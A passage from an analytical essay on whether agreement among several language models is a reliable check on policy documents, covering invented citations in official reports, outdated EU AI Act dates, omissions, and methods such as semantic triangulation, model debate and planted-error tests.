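These correlations alone don't prove that ambiguity caused the disagreement, because some texts may just be hard. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions for spotting references to an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' alpha with those people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions. The researchers wrote the new rules after coding the same 100 texts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

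Nakamura et al. and Najera et al. both propose using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should read. This method will find some ambiguous texts but miss others. Nakamura et al. measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that put the text in the category. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where the people were unanimous and about 0.25 where they were split. With 13 models, an 11-to-2 split gives 0.26, so even on texts that divided three attentive readers, the models typically leaned heavily one way.

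They also suggest reporting a range instead of forcing every unclear text into a category. Suppose an agency has 1,000 comments, of which 700 are clear and 420 of those support the rule. If all 300 unclear comments opposed it, support would be 42%, and if they all supported it, 72%. The agency would therefore report support as between 42% and 72%. The width of the range depends on how many comments are unclear. Disagreement between models gives only a rough estimate of that number, so people read a random sample to correct the estimate. If the models disagree on 20% of comments but the readers find 30% of their sample unclear, the calculation uses 30%.

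### When models share a reading that people don't

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) offers evidence for a less reassuring interpretation. Software projects now keep files of instructions for AI coding agents, such as which tests to run and whether to disclose the use of AI. These are private rules rather than public policy, but coding them for analysis is much like coding a regulation because both require separating rules from descriptions and deciding what each rule governs.

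Three Claude models classified statements from thousands of these files. Human coders in an earlier study had sorted 324 such files by the types of instruction they contained. Cohen's kappa was 0.67 to 0.80 between the models but only 0.46 to 0.52 between the models and the human coders. The classification would have looked considerably more reliable if the models' agreement had been the only check.

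Zarzycki then coded 60 statements before seeing the models' answers. Leaving out statements that either side had called references, he and the models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description 82% to 83% of the time. They chose the same subject area, out of ten, only 43% to 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from lines that describe something, point to it and give an order at once. The models often filed a list of commands under "reference", while Zarzycki read it as a rule. The models tended to resolve this ambiguity in the same way, so their answers did not reveal it.

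The same exercise shows how much blind review matters. Zarzycki accepted the models' free-text description of a statement's subject 95% of the time after seeing their output. When he worked blind from a list of 57 subjects, he chose the same one as the models only 32% to 37% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing from a long list is harder than approving a phrase. But the gap is a reason for caution about the 96.8% approval rate in the university-policy study, whose spot check was not blind.

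The study has several limitations. All three models come from Anthropic, and a panel from different developers might agree less. The models also devised the subject categories, except those used in the comparison with the earlier human coders. Zarzycki reviewed only 60 of the 100 statements drawn, and because he was the only reviewer, we can't tell whether his reading or the models' was more unusual. The warning sign is that the models agreed with each other much more than with a person. The coefficient of about 0.5 between a model and a person isn't low by the standard of the political-science tasks.

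The two interpretations are compatible. What agreement or disagreement means depends on how people read the same texts, so a reviewer needs at least two people to code a sample separately:

| | People agree with each other | People are split |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | If they match the people, the text is probably clear. If they don't, the models probably share a mistake or a habit. | The models are hiding an ambiguity. |
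| **Models disagree** | Some models are probably too weak or misread the instructions. | The text or the codebook is probably ambiguous. |

Someone who has only the models' answers can tell which row applies but not which column.

### Scoring AI policies against a rubric

Agreement between different *methods* might be better evidence, as the surveyors' and epidemiologists' versions of triangulation suggest. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores AI laws and policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a rubric of weighted items, with 31 items across the five rubrics. The program cuts a document into overlapping 200-word passages, uses a text encoder to score how similar each passage is to each rubric item, and keeps the highest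 score for each item.

The team developed the rubrics using 24 expert interviews and 91 model policies. The tool scored 73 of those policies highest on the goal under which the team had already filed them. This agreement is weak support for the tool because the same policies had shaped the rubrics.

Carvão and colleagues tested the tool on 883 US documents from an outside source, AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. They spot-checked the tool's classifications by hand against AGORA's own subject tags. They also had GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 classify the documents, and the tool and both models gave broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. Similar totals are a much weaker test than agreement on individual documents, because two classifiers could each file 100 documents under antitrust without choosing any of the same ones.

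The three differed mainly over safety and national security. Both rubrics include cybersecurity, and the 20 model policies that the team chose as examples of safety scored slightly higher on national security (an average of 54.7, compared with 53.3). As with the SNAP rubric, overlapping categories made disagreement likely before any model had read a document.

On single documents, the tool and the commercial models gave very different profiles. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both scored antitrust at 100, and scored industrial policy at 2.5 and 0 respectively. The tool scored antitrust at 50 and industrial policy at 39. Carvão and colleagues see this as a sign that commercial models reduce a law to its main topic, and say that the tool's more even scores capture secondary provisions.

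Their own numbers suggest another explanation, which is that almost any two passages of legal prose get a fairly high similarity score. The AI part of a US defence authorisation act scored 49 on antitrust, almost the same as the Digital Markets Act, and it is hard to believe that a defence act is nearly as concerned with competition as a competition law. The researchers partly concede this when they note that this kind of program compresses its scores into a narrow range. DeepSeek gave the defence act 0 for antitrust, which may well be closer to the truth. The similarity tool also measures only whether a topic is present, so a clause that exempts companies from safety testing can score as highly on testing as one that requires it.

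Carvão and colleagues call combining keyword counts, topic clusters and similarity scores methodological triangulation. But all three methods analyse the same documents and miss exemptions, so by the standard of Lawlor and colleagues their agreement adds little evidence. The AGORA test supports using the tool to sort a large collection by topic, but not to compare how strongly two laws pursue a goal.

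### When models agree on a recommendation

Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would change if they weighted the criteria differently. In their safety rubric, testing requirements count for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%. The experts they interviewed also disagreed about the goals. For example, some wanted energy and the environment to have a separate score, while others thought they belonged under industrial policy.

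The weights alone can decide which of two bills scores higher. Suppose Bill A scores 80 on testing and 20 on whistleblower protection, while Bill B scores 40 and 90. With weights of 25% for testing and 10% for whistleblower protection, these two items give Bill A 22 points and Bill B 19. Swapping the weights gives Bill A 13 and Bill B 26.5. Two analysts who used different weights could therefore agree on every fact and still recommend different bills.

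If ten models all recommend Bill A, their agreement may reflect a shared value judgment that testing matters more than whistleblower protection. In that case, an eleventh model with the same priorities would add nothing to the case for the bill. No document can settle which matters more, so a legislator who cares more about whistleblowers has no reason to defer to the models, however many agree.

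Models may agree on a recommendation because they share a value, because they rely on the same forecast, or because they have learned to give the conventional answer. A user can partly separate these explanations by changing a factual premise and asking again. If ten models recommend a council's 90-night cap on holiday lets, the user can tell them to assume that the cap would leave rents unchanged. If most then drop the recommendation, it depended on the rent forecast, which needs its own evidence. If they still recommend the cap, they are relying on something else, such as quieter neighbourhoods or a habit of favouring regulation, and the council has to decide how much that matters.

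## Which errors in official documents would the comparison catch or miss?

Comparing model outputs would probably have flagged most of the invented references that people found in official documents in 2025 and 2026, but looking up each reference would have exposed them with less work. The comparison is a much weaker check on real sources that don't support the claim, laws that changed after the models' training ended, and points that every output leaves out. In the AI Act example, it led the official to check a true claim and accept a false one.

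### How people found the errors

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy on 26 April 2026, three weeks after the cabinet had approved it for public comment. The technology news site TechCentral reports that News24 journalists found references to articles that don't exist, and that several of the supposed authors had never written about the topics. An internal investigation confirmed the finding. At least six of the 67 sources were fictitious, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One, cited by iAfrica. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checking.

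In 2025, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a report on cyber threats in which 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a public university in Germany, counted the errors, and *Der Spiegel* reported the count. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes the faulty references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous", so some may be bad links to real pages. ENISA corrected some links in a later version.

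The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. In August 2025, the *Australian Financial Review* reported concerns about it, and academics alleged that it contained fake references and quotations. According to iAfrica, Deloitte confirmed in an email the next month that generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list, and the firm published a corrected version. In November, journalists found fake citations in a 526-page health report that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

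The best-documented case is a set of new funding notices that the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in June 2026 for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The notices required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works, and cited seven articles. Two counties and two organisations sued. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes how Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' attorneys, checked all seven citations and reported the results in a sworn declaration.

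The plaintiffs' brief, available from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), summarises her findings. Two of the articles do not exist. Three others name real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles only resemble those of articles the authors published elsewhere. The real articles don't support the department's claims either. One is a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, although the notice cited it on adolescents' decisions about sex. Another is a review of family planning methods, although the notice cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

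Judge Christopher Cooper agreed that some of the studies appeared not to exist or not to support the notices. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes him as calling this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". A Croatian news report, 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*, stresses that he did not find that the department had used AI. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred the department from applying the new policy, within limits set out in his opinion, until the court's final ruling. His reasons included both the citations and the department's failure to explain why every programme should teach abstinence.

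Outsiders found the errors in all four cases, and none of the accounts mentions anyone comparing model outputs.

### Would a comparison have flagged them?

Suppose South Africa's officials had asked three other models for literature on each topic in the draft policy. The models would probably have omitted most of the six invented articles, but also many of the real ones, because most topics have far more literature than a model cites in one answer. If five of the six invented references and 30 of the 61 others had been missing from the answers, the officials would have had 35 references to look up and would still have missed a fake. Looking up all 67 would have taken about twice as long, but wouldn't have depended on which articles the models mentioned.

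A program can do most of this work. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) searched three scholarly databases automatically, with a median response time of 1.2 seconds per citation. At that speed, South Africa's 67 references would take 80 seconds to check and ENISA's 492 footnotes about ten minutes. For footnotes that point to web pages, the program would have to open the link rather than search a database.

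A match in the databases is more reliable than a failure to find one. Naser tested the program by having GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the citations. All 75 that the program had marked as confirmed were real, but so were 8 of the 75 that it had marked as invented. A person should therefore try to find any unmatched reference before calling it fake. This matters especially for governance text, which often cites government reports that scholarly databases may not list.

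A title search could miss some of the citation errors in the US notices. Naser's program scores each possible match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and it confirms a citation at 80. If the authors and year are right, the two titles need to share only two-thirds of their distinct words, since 0.6 × 66.7 + 40 = 80. The journal doesn't count. The three citations with real authors, altered titles and the wrong journals might well have passed.

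A panel of models might have done better on those three. If asked whether body literacy makes girls more likely to remain abstinent, several models might have answered that they could not cite any evidence that it does. Those answers would have been a good reason to open the article, but only reading it can settle whether it supports the claim.

Comparing outputs would have been almost useless for checking the quotations in Deloitte's report. A model may fail to reproduce a real sentence from a long document because it never learned it word for word, so the failure is weak evidence that a quotation is fake. Anyone with the document can search it for the sentence in seconds.

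*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) measures how well a check against the source can work. A program extracted 264 citations from 50 court judgments, and human annotators found 31 of them to be false. A filter removed 29 of the 31, along with 7 of the 233 valid citations. The two false citations it missed combined a year and a number from the judgment with the wrong issuing authority, an error a careful reader would notice.

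### How often do invented references recur?

Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI research, and collected 69,557 citations. The program classed 42% of them as invented, with rates ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%, so newer models were not always better. Most of the models were smaller or cheaper ones from 2024 and 2025, so today's strongest models may invent fewer references.

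Of the works that at least three models named, 95.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that one model named in at least two separate runs. The rest were apparently invented, though the true shares of invented works are probably lower, because the databases failed to find some real works.

This is fairly strong evidence that agreement helps with references. An invented title has to recur almost word for word to pass, which is much less likely than two models picking the same wrong option from a list of four. But the figures don't show how many real references would fail the test. The real works cited had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, so most were well known. A real but obscure source, such as a council's own survey of holiday lets, would rarely appear in three models' outputs.

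All ten models produced more invented references when asked for recent work than when asked for classic work. Naser gives rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classic work. These don't fit the overall rate of 42%, since both are higher, and may cover only part of the data. The difference is still a concern for policy drafts on new subjects, where most of the relevant literature is recent.

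*GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of invalid citations varied even more widely among 13 models, from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. Turning on web search had no consistent effect, so a reviewer would still need to open the reference even if the panel could search the web.

Questioning a model repeatedly about a reference helps somewhat in catching false ones. Agrawal and colleagues asked indirect questions, such as who wrote the paper, and checked whether the answers stayed the same. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that this lowered the false discovery rate by 20–30%. If that is a relative reduction, most of the false references remained.

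Invented references may recur more often as they enter the published record. Naser warns that once a fake citation is in print, later authors can copy it. A model with web search could then find the fake citation in a government report and treat the report as evidence that the cited article exists. Counting the pages that cite the article would make the error look more credible, but checking the journal's table of contents would expose it.

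### What was true in the AI Act example?

The official's draft made four claims about the EU AI Act, and three other models answered the same questions without seeing it. The outcome was:

| Claim in the draft | Models that agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Two of three | True |
| High-risk duties begin on 2 August 2026 | Three of three | False since July 2026 |
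| Lindqvist and Moreau's 2024 paper | One of three | The paper does not exist |
| The Commission should publish a shorter guide | Three of three | A recommendation, so neither true nor false |

Article 101 of the act sets the fine. Model C's answer, 7% or €35 million, is the maximum fine for a different breach, using AI for a prohibited purpose. The paper is an invention that model B happened to repeat.

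The date changed when the EU amended the act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) responded to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, a page on an independent information site, the amendment delayed the duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The page lists a 12-month delay for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The draft's claim was therefore too broad even before the amendment, because the duties for Annex I products were never due in 2026.

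Three models whose training text ends before July 2026 would probably agree on the old date whether or not the law had since changed, so their agreement is no evidence that the date is still correct (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

Both acceptance rules passed the false date, and the stricter one, which requires all three models to agree, also sent the correct fine to a person. If one of the models had given the new dates from the Omnibus, the stricter rule would have caught the error. The two-out-of-three rule would still have accepted the false date, because the other two models gave it.

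Even checking the primary source could have failed here, because the act as published in 2024 still contains the old dates, so the official needs the amended text. A web search could also mislead, since some recent pages correctly mention August 2026. The law firm Cobalt, for example, notes that the act's transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026.

Other changes are easier to overlook than a changed date. The act used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures to support that understanding. Older models would probably all give "ensure", and a program that matches claims by meaning might treat the new wording as a paraphrase.

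### Six kinds of failure

A summary can also become false by leaving out a legal condition. The Omnibus bans the sale of AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, but only if the provider intended the system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. "The EU bans AI systems that can generate such images" leaves out the safeguards and describes a ban that would cover many general image generators. If every model shortens the rule this way, the outputs agree on a false claim. If one output keeps the condition, a checker may mark the draft's claim as "absent" from it instead of "contradicted", because a ban on systems without safeguards doesn't by itself rule out a wider ban.

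Models can also pick up the same error from a document they all read. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the ban on these images, a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and a deadline for marking AI-generated content all take effect on 2 December 2026. If the official attached a news story with that headline to the prompt, every model on the panel might repeat it.

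| Failure | Example | What the panel shows | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Lindqvist and Moreau's paper | Usually absent from other outputs, but sometimes repeated | Look for the work in the journal or a library catalogue |
| Outdated law | High-risk duties from August 2026 | Agreement, if every model's training ended before the change | Open the current text and look for amendments |
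| Shared omission | No mention of lower fine limits for smaller firms | Nothing | Compare the draft with a list of points taken from the law |
| Error inherited from a source | "The AI Act was delayed" | Agreement, perhaps with the same page cited | Trace the claim back to the law or the original data |
| Dropped legal condition | A ban without its clause on safeguards | Agreement, or a mark of "absent" | Read the whole provision, with its definitions and exceptions |
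| Agreed value judgement | The Commission should publish a shorter guide | Agreement | No document settles it, though its factual premises can be checked |

### Why are omissions the hardest to detect?

An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because it leaves nothing on the page to look up. A comparison that starts by listing the draft's claims will miss whatever the draft leaves out. The official's table, for example, had four rows because the draft made four claims.

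The draft recommends a guide for small firms, for example, but doesn't mention that many fines under the act are lower for them. Their maximum fine is the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, instead of the higher. The Omnibus extended this rule to companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. If such a company has a turnover of €100 million, a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million is now capped at €3 million. The rule doesn't cover the fine in the draft, which is for providers of general-purpose models, but a reader from a small firm would still want to know about the rule.

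The official could run the comparison in reverse, by splitting the other outputs into claims and looking for any that the draft lacks. This would catch an omission if at least one other output includes the missing point. It would also flag many details that the draft can reasonably leave out, so someone would have to decide which omissions matter.

The reverse comparison fails when every model omits the same point. If each of three models independently had a 30% chance of mentioning the lower limits, all three would omit them about 34% of the time (0.7³). The real figure could be much higher, because models may tend to skip the same unusual points.

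Omissions are also hard to count. A researcher can estimate how many claims in a draft are false by checking a sample of them, but estimating how much is missing requires reading the source in full and deciding what a good summary should contain. A study of 694 university policies judged this too expensive. Tests that score models on set questions don't solve the problem, because they measure what models get wrong when asked, and an omission concerns something nobody asked about.

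In the case of the US funding notices, the plaintiffs found an omission by comparing the 2026 notice with its 2023 predecessor, which had pointed applicants to the department's own review of which programmes work. The new notice doesn't mention that review. The plaintiffs call this an unexplained departure from past practice, and the court has not yet made a final ruling. If the department had asked ten models to summarise the new notice, all ten could have produced accurate summaries without mentioning the review. Comparing the two notices revealed the omission, but it couldn't reveal anything missing from both.

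## What makes the check stronger?

A panel of models becomes a better check when it is given something its members don't already share, such as a question that needs a different method or a document that is new to them. Rewording the prompt, adding similar models and letting the models discuss their answers help much less. For claims about sources and laws, reading the document itself is a better check than any change to the panel, so comparing the models' outputs is most useful for deciding what a person should read next.

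### Asking a question that needs a different method

If several outputs contain the same error, rewording the question will often reproduce it. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) address this problem for computer code in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*. Their method, semantic triangulation, turns the original problem into one that needs a different program but whose correct answer has a known relation to the original problem's correct answer.

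Suppose a program calculates a deadline from a starting date and a number of days. The partner problem is to find the starting date from the deadline and the number of days. If both programs are right, feeding the first one's answer into the second gives back the original date. If the first wrongly skips weekends, the dates won't match unless the second makes the corresponding mistake. Two attempts at the original problem could easily both skip weekends and so agree on the wrong deadline.

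The partner problem must be different enough that a model is unlikely to make the same mistake on both. Each possible solution to one problem, right or wrong, must also match exactly one possible solution to the other, and right solutions must match right ones. Reversing some problems gives more than one answer. For example, 2 and −2 both have the square 4, so the partner program must list every number whose square is 4.

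The method works by separating common errors from each other. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, makes one common mistake 40% of the time, and makes each of three rare mistakes 10% of the time. If two attempts agree, the probability that they are right is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.32

Now suppose the partner problem is equally easy, but a different mistake is the common one there. The probability that two matching programs are right becomes

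0.3² / (0.3² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1²) = 0.47

Dai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how models err, some transformation with this effect exists. The proof doesn't show that reversing a problem is such a transformation, so they tested reversal on 175 programming-contest problems from early 2025. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 30 programs per problem. A match with a partner program raised the probability that a program was correct by 24% on average over the strongest competing check. Translating the problem into Chinese and comparing the answers brought little improvement, which suggests that rewording a prompt may also be a weak check.

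The full method gives no answer when it finds no match. On the problems it answered, it was 8% more reliable than accepting any program that at least half the attempts agreed on. The advantage was 14% on 31 problems with more than one right answer, where voting can divide votes among the correct programs and favour a common error. The method took 2.5 times as long as a simple vote and used 4.9 times as many tokens.

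In about two-thirds of its failures, it rejected every correct program, usually because the models couldn't solve the partner problem. In another 17%, both programs contained the same error, often because a model had solved the reversed problem by using its solution to the original.

This second kind of failure would be common with legal text. Suppose the user asks for the maximum fine for an AI company with a turnover of €2 billion, and then asks what turnover would result in that fine. Under the correct 3% rule, the answers are €60 million and €2 billion. A model that has learned 7% instead will answer €140 million, and will also return €2 billion when the question is reversed. Reversing the question therefore tests only whether the model applies its rule consistently, and can't detect that the rule is wrong.

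Reversing a question can still expose a dropped condition. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so every turnover up to €500 million leads to a maximum of €15 million. If asked which turnovers lead to that maximum, a model that ignores the fixed sum would answer only €500 million. The method should therefore suit deadlines, thresholds and formulas, especially if the user supplies the act. It is less suitable for yes/no questions, which are common in law. Even in programming, such questions are hard to reverse because a huge number of inputs can lead to the same answer.

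### Asking about neighbouring facts

A model can answer a question correctly every time and still change its answer under slight pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8%. For example, when asked which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always answered Marcelo Viana until it was shown other agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

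To find fragile answers in advance, Xu and colleagues ask about related facts, such as other events in Viana's career. Their score is

score = share of right answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours

If a model is always right on the main question but right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time on three neighbours, the score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 0.42. An ordinary average of the neighbours would be 0.60, so the score penalises a single large gap more heavily.

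The researchers tested four models on facts that each model had answered correctly every time, and compared the highest-scoring 35% of those facts to the lowest-scoring 35%. After the models saw misleading answers from supposed peers, accuracy fell by 11% to 19% on the high-scoring facts and by 23% to 29% on the low-scoring ones.

These results show that a correct answer is harder to dislodge when the model also gets related facts right. But consistency with related answers doesn't establish that an answer is true, because a misconception can come with a whole set of consistent errors. Calculating the score requires knowing the right answers and making about 110 requests to the model for each fact. Xu and colleagues excluded facts that change over time, a category that includes much of the law.

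An easier version is to ask each model one related question whose answer is easy to look up. In the AI Act example, the official could have asked the models to list the act's amendments. A model that left out the July 2026 Omnibus would be a poor source for the current dates, whatever it answered about high-risk systems. A model that listed the Omnibus could still have the new dates wrong, but the question would probably have shown that the unanimous answer was unreliable.

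### Comparing sources and reasons

To catch an error inherited from a document, the user can give each model a different one, such as the act, the regulator's guidance and a legal commentary. This is closer to what Lawlor and colleagues mean by triangulation, provided the commentary wasn't copied from the guidance. Finding suitable documents takes time. The method is also more useful for checking disputed interpretations than a law's wording, which the user can read in the act itself.

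The user can also compare the models' reasons. *Do Four LLMs Think Independently?*, a forum post, reports an experiment in which Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Grok judged six claims, ranging from the boiling point of water to whether open-source AI is safer than closed AI. Each model gave a verdict on each claim and three pieces of evidence for it, which were specific facts, studies or mechanisms. All four gave the same verdict on every claim, but the average Jaccard overlap between their evidence was only about 0.14. With that figure, the formula for the effective number of models gives 2.83, which the post describes as nearly three independent witnesses.

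That conclusion is much too strong because the formula requires the correlation between the models' errors, not the overlap between their words. Models that gave the same reason in different words would look independent. The post acknowledges that its word-based measure is crude, that six claims is a small sample, and that the models may have invented some of the evidence.

Asking for reasons is still worthwhile because it gives the reviewer a source to check. If the official had asked each model for the article and paragraph that set the maximum fine, model C would probably have cited the paragraph of Article 99 on prohibited uses of AI. The fine in the draft comes from Article 101, on general-purpose models, so the cause of the disagreement would have been obvious. The models' reasons can also show that several relied on the same web page.

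### Does better retrieval solve the problem?

Retrieval should help when models rely on outdated law, because a program can give them the current text. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval on questions about AI policy. The researchers built a system that searches 947 documents from AGORA, the collection of AI laws and policies that Carvão and colleagues also used, and passes what it finds to Mistral-7B, a small open model. They asked the system 300 questions based on expert commentary.

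Without retrieval, Mistral-7B scored 0.581 out of 1 for accuracy. It scored 0.605 with a standard search program and 0.580 with one the researchers had trained on policy documents. With 300 questions, these differences are too small to be reliable. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without retrieval, so the choice of model mattered much more than retrieval, though the researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 with retrieval.

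On 50 test searches, the trained search program tended to rank the first relevant passage higher than the standard program did. But its first 20 results contained about half of the relevant passages, compared with 59% for the standard program. The missed passages matter in law because one of them may contain an exception to a passage that was found.

Some questions were about recent policies that weren't in the collection. For these, the search program often returned related but older documents, and the model answered confidently from them. The search program also returned passages from the wrong country when two countries' policies used similar language. Someone should therefore make sure the collection contains the current law before asking the panel about it.

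### Giving reliable models more weight

A simple vote gives a weak model as much weight as a strong one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offer an alternative that estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, even when nobody has the right answers. They developed it for errors in patient records.

For a panel of models, the program can start by treating the majority verdict on each claim as true. It then estimates how often each model marks true claims as supported and how often it marks false ones as supported. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is true, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

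Suppose the program estimates that model A marks 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones as supported, while models B and C each mark 80% and 60%. If B and C support a claim but A doesn't, a majority vote accepts it. The likelihood ratio is

(0.05 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.60)² = 0.10

A reader who started at 50% confidence should fall to about 9%, because A's one objection outweighs two weak endorsements.

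Multiplying the ratios assumes that the models' errors are independent. The method can fail badly if B and C often share errors, because it has no answer key and estimates reliability from how well the models agree. B and C will look accurate when they repeat each other's mistakes, and A will look unreliable for contradicting them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the method on a panel of nine models. On MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On the other three sets, it was at most 0.8 points better than the vote. The best single model beat every method of combining the verdicts on three of the four sets. Keeping only the best model from each of seven families didn't help either, because those seven were equivalent to only 1.93 independent models.

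*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends Dawid and Skene's method to account for how the meanings of different answers are related. It reports better results than earlier methods on three sets of general questions, both at finding true answers and at declining to give false ones. But how two answers are related is a different matter from whether two models tend to share errors, so the extension may not solve the main problem.

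If a user has questions with known answers, a program can learn from them which patterns of agreement to trust. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) trained such a program on the outputs of three small open models. The program uses the similarity of the answers, the coherence of each explanation, and each model's stated confidence and past accuracy. On four sets of general questions, it averaged 60.3%, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote.

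That is a larger gain than the voting rules tested by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues achieved, but the study has problems. One of its case studies describes most models repeating a myth about vaccines while two others answer cautiously, which is impossible because the study used only three models. The program learned from 800 questions in each set and was tested on similar ones. A ministry would need hundreds of checked claims about its own area of law to train its own program. It would also have to query three models for each question and retrain the program whenever it replaced a model. Kallem warns that if all the models share a bias, the program may amplify it.

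### Should the models debate?

In a debate, models receive each other's answers and can revise their own. This can correct a slip, but it can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. Hu points out in the July 2026 preprint *One Axis, No Brake* that it is hard to block harmful revisions while keeping helpful ones. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so anyone who could reliably block harmful revisions would already know which answers were right.

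Hu gave small open models multiple-choice questions, then showed them how other models had supposedly answered. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After seeing three peers choose the opposite, it switched to their answer.

Hu also let groups of models revise their answers together. On TruthfulQA, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, while groups that started mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time. Increasing group size from 6 models to 24 made no difference, and a mixed group did worse than its best member in all three trials.

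A simple vote would also have failed in the groups that started mostly wrong, but disagreement may have been visible before the debate. If four models accept a false claim and two reject it, a strict rule sends the claim to a person. If the debate then leads those two to accept the claim, it passes unanimously, even though nobody has looked at any new evidence.

The first answers can affect how much pressure a model faces. In Hu's test of single revisions, models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers disagreed. Xu and colleagues likewise found that one correct peer made models less likely to follow the others. In Hu's groups, however, a correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time, though these figures are based on only 5 to 21 questions.

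Hu sensibly recommends adding outside evidence, such as a retrieved document, before the models revise, but the experiments didn't test this. The groups were small and mostly from one model family, and in the single-revision test the models saw only their peers' choices, with no arguments. Anyone who wants a debate should save the models' first answers and measure agreement on those. The later discussion may still turn up an argument or a source that a person can check.

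### Testing the panel with planted errors

A user can measure how well a panel works by giving it claims known to be false. The user copies a text whose claims someone has already checked, changes some of the claims to make them false, and runs the usual comparison. If the panel accepts 6 of 40 planted errors, its miss rate is 15%. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 29%. Even if the panel accepted none of the 40, the true miss rate could be as high as 9%. Estimating a 15% miss rate to within about five points takes around 200 planted errors.

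The test should also include true claims, because a panel that rejects everything would have a miss rate of zero. If the panel accepts 36 of 40 true claims and has a miss rate of 0.15, the likelihood ratio of acceptance is 0.90/0.15 = 6. In a report with 270 true claims and 30 false ones, it would accept about 243 true claims and 4 or 5 false ones, though given the interval for the miss rate, anywhere from 2 to 9 false ones is plausible.

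Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones. If someone changes a registration limit from 30 days to 47, the panel's models are unlikely to give 47 too. Real errors often come from an old law, a popular misconception or a faulty web page, and the same source may have caused the same error in the panel's answers. A low miss rate on arbitrary changes therefore doesn't show that the panel would catch a date taken from an old law.

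More realistic errors make the test harder. The user can restore the old wording of an amended law, remove an exception, swap in a rule from a neighbouring country, or cite a real article for something that isn't in it. The user should keep the results for each kind separate, because a panel may catch nearly all the invented titles and none of the outdated laws. But dividing 40 errors among five kinds leaves only eight of each, and a panel that catches all eight could still miss about a third of errors of that kind in the long run.

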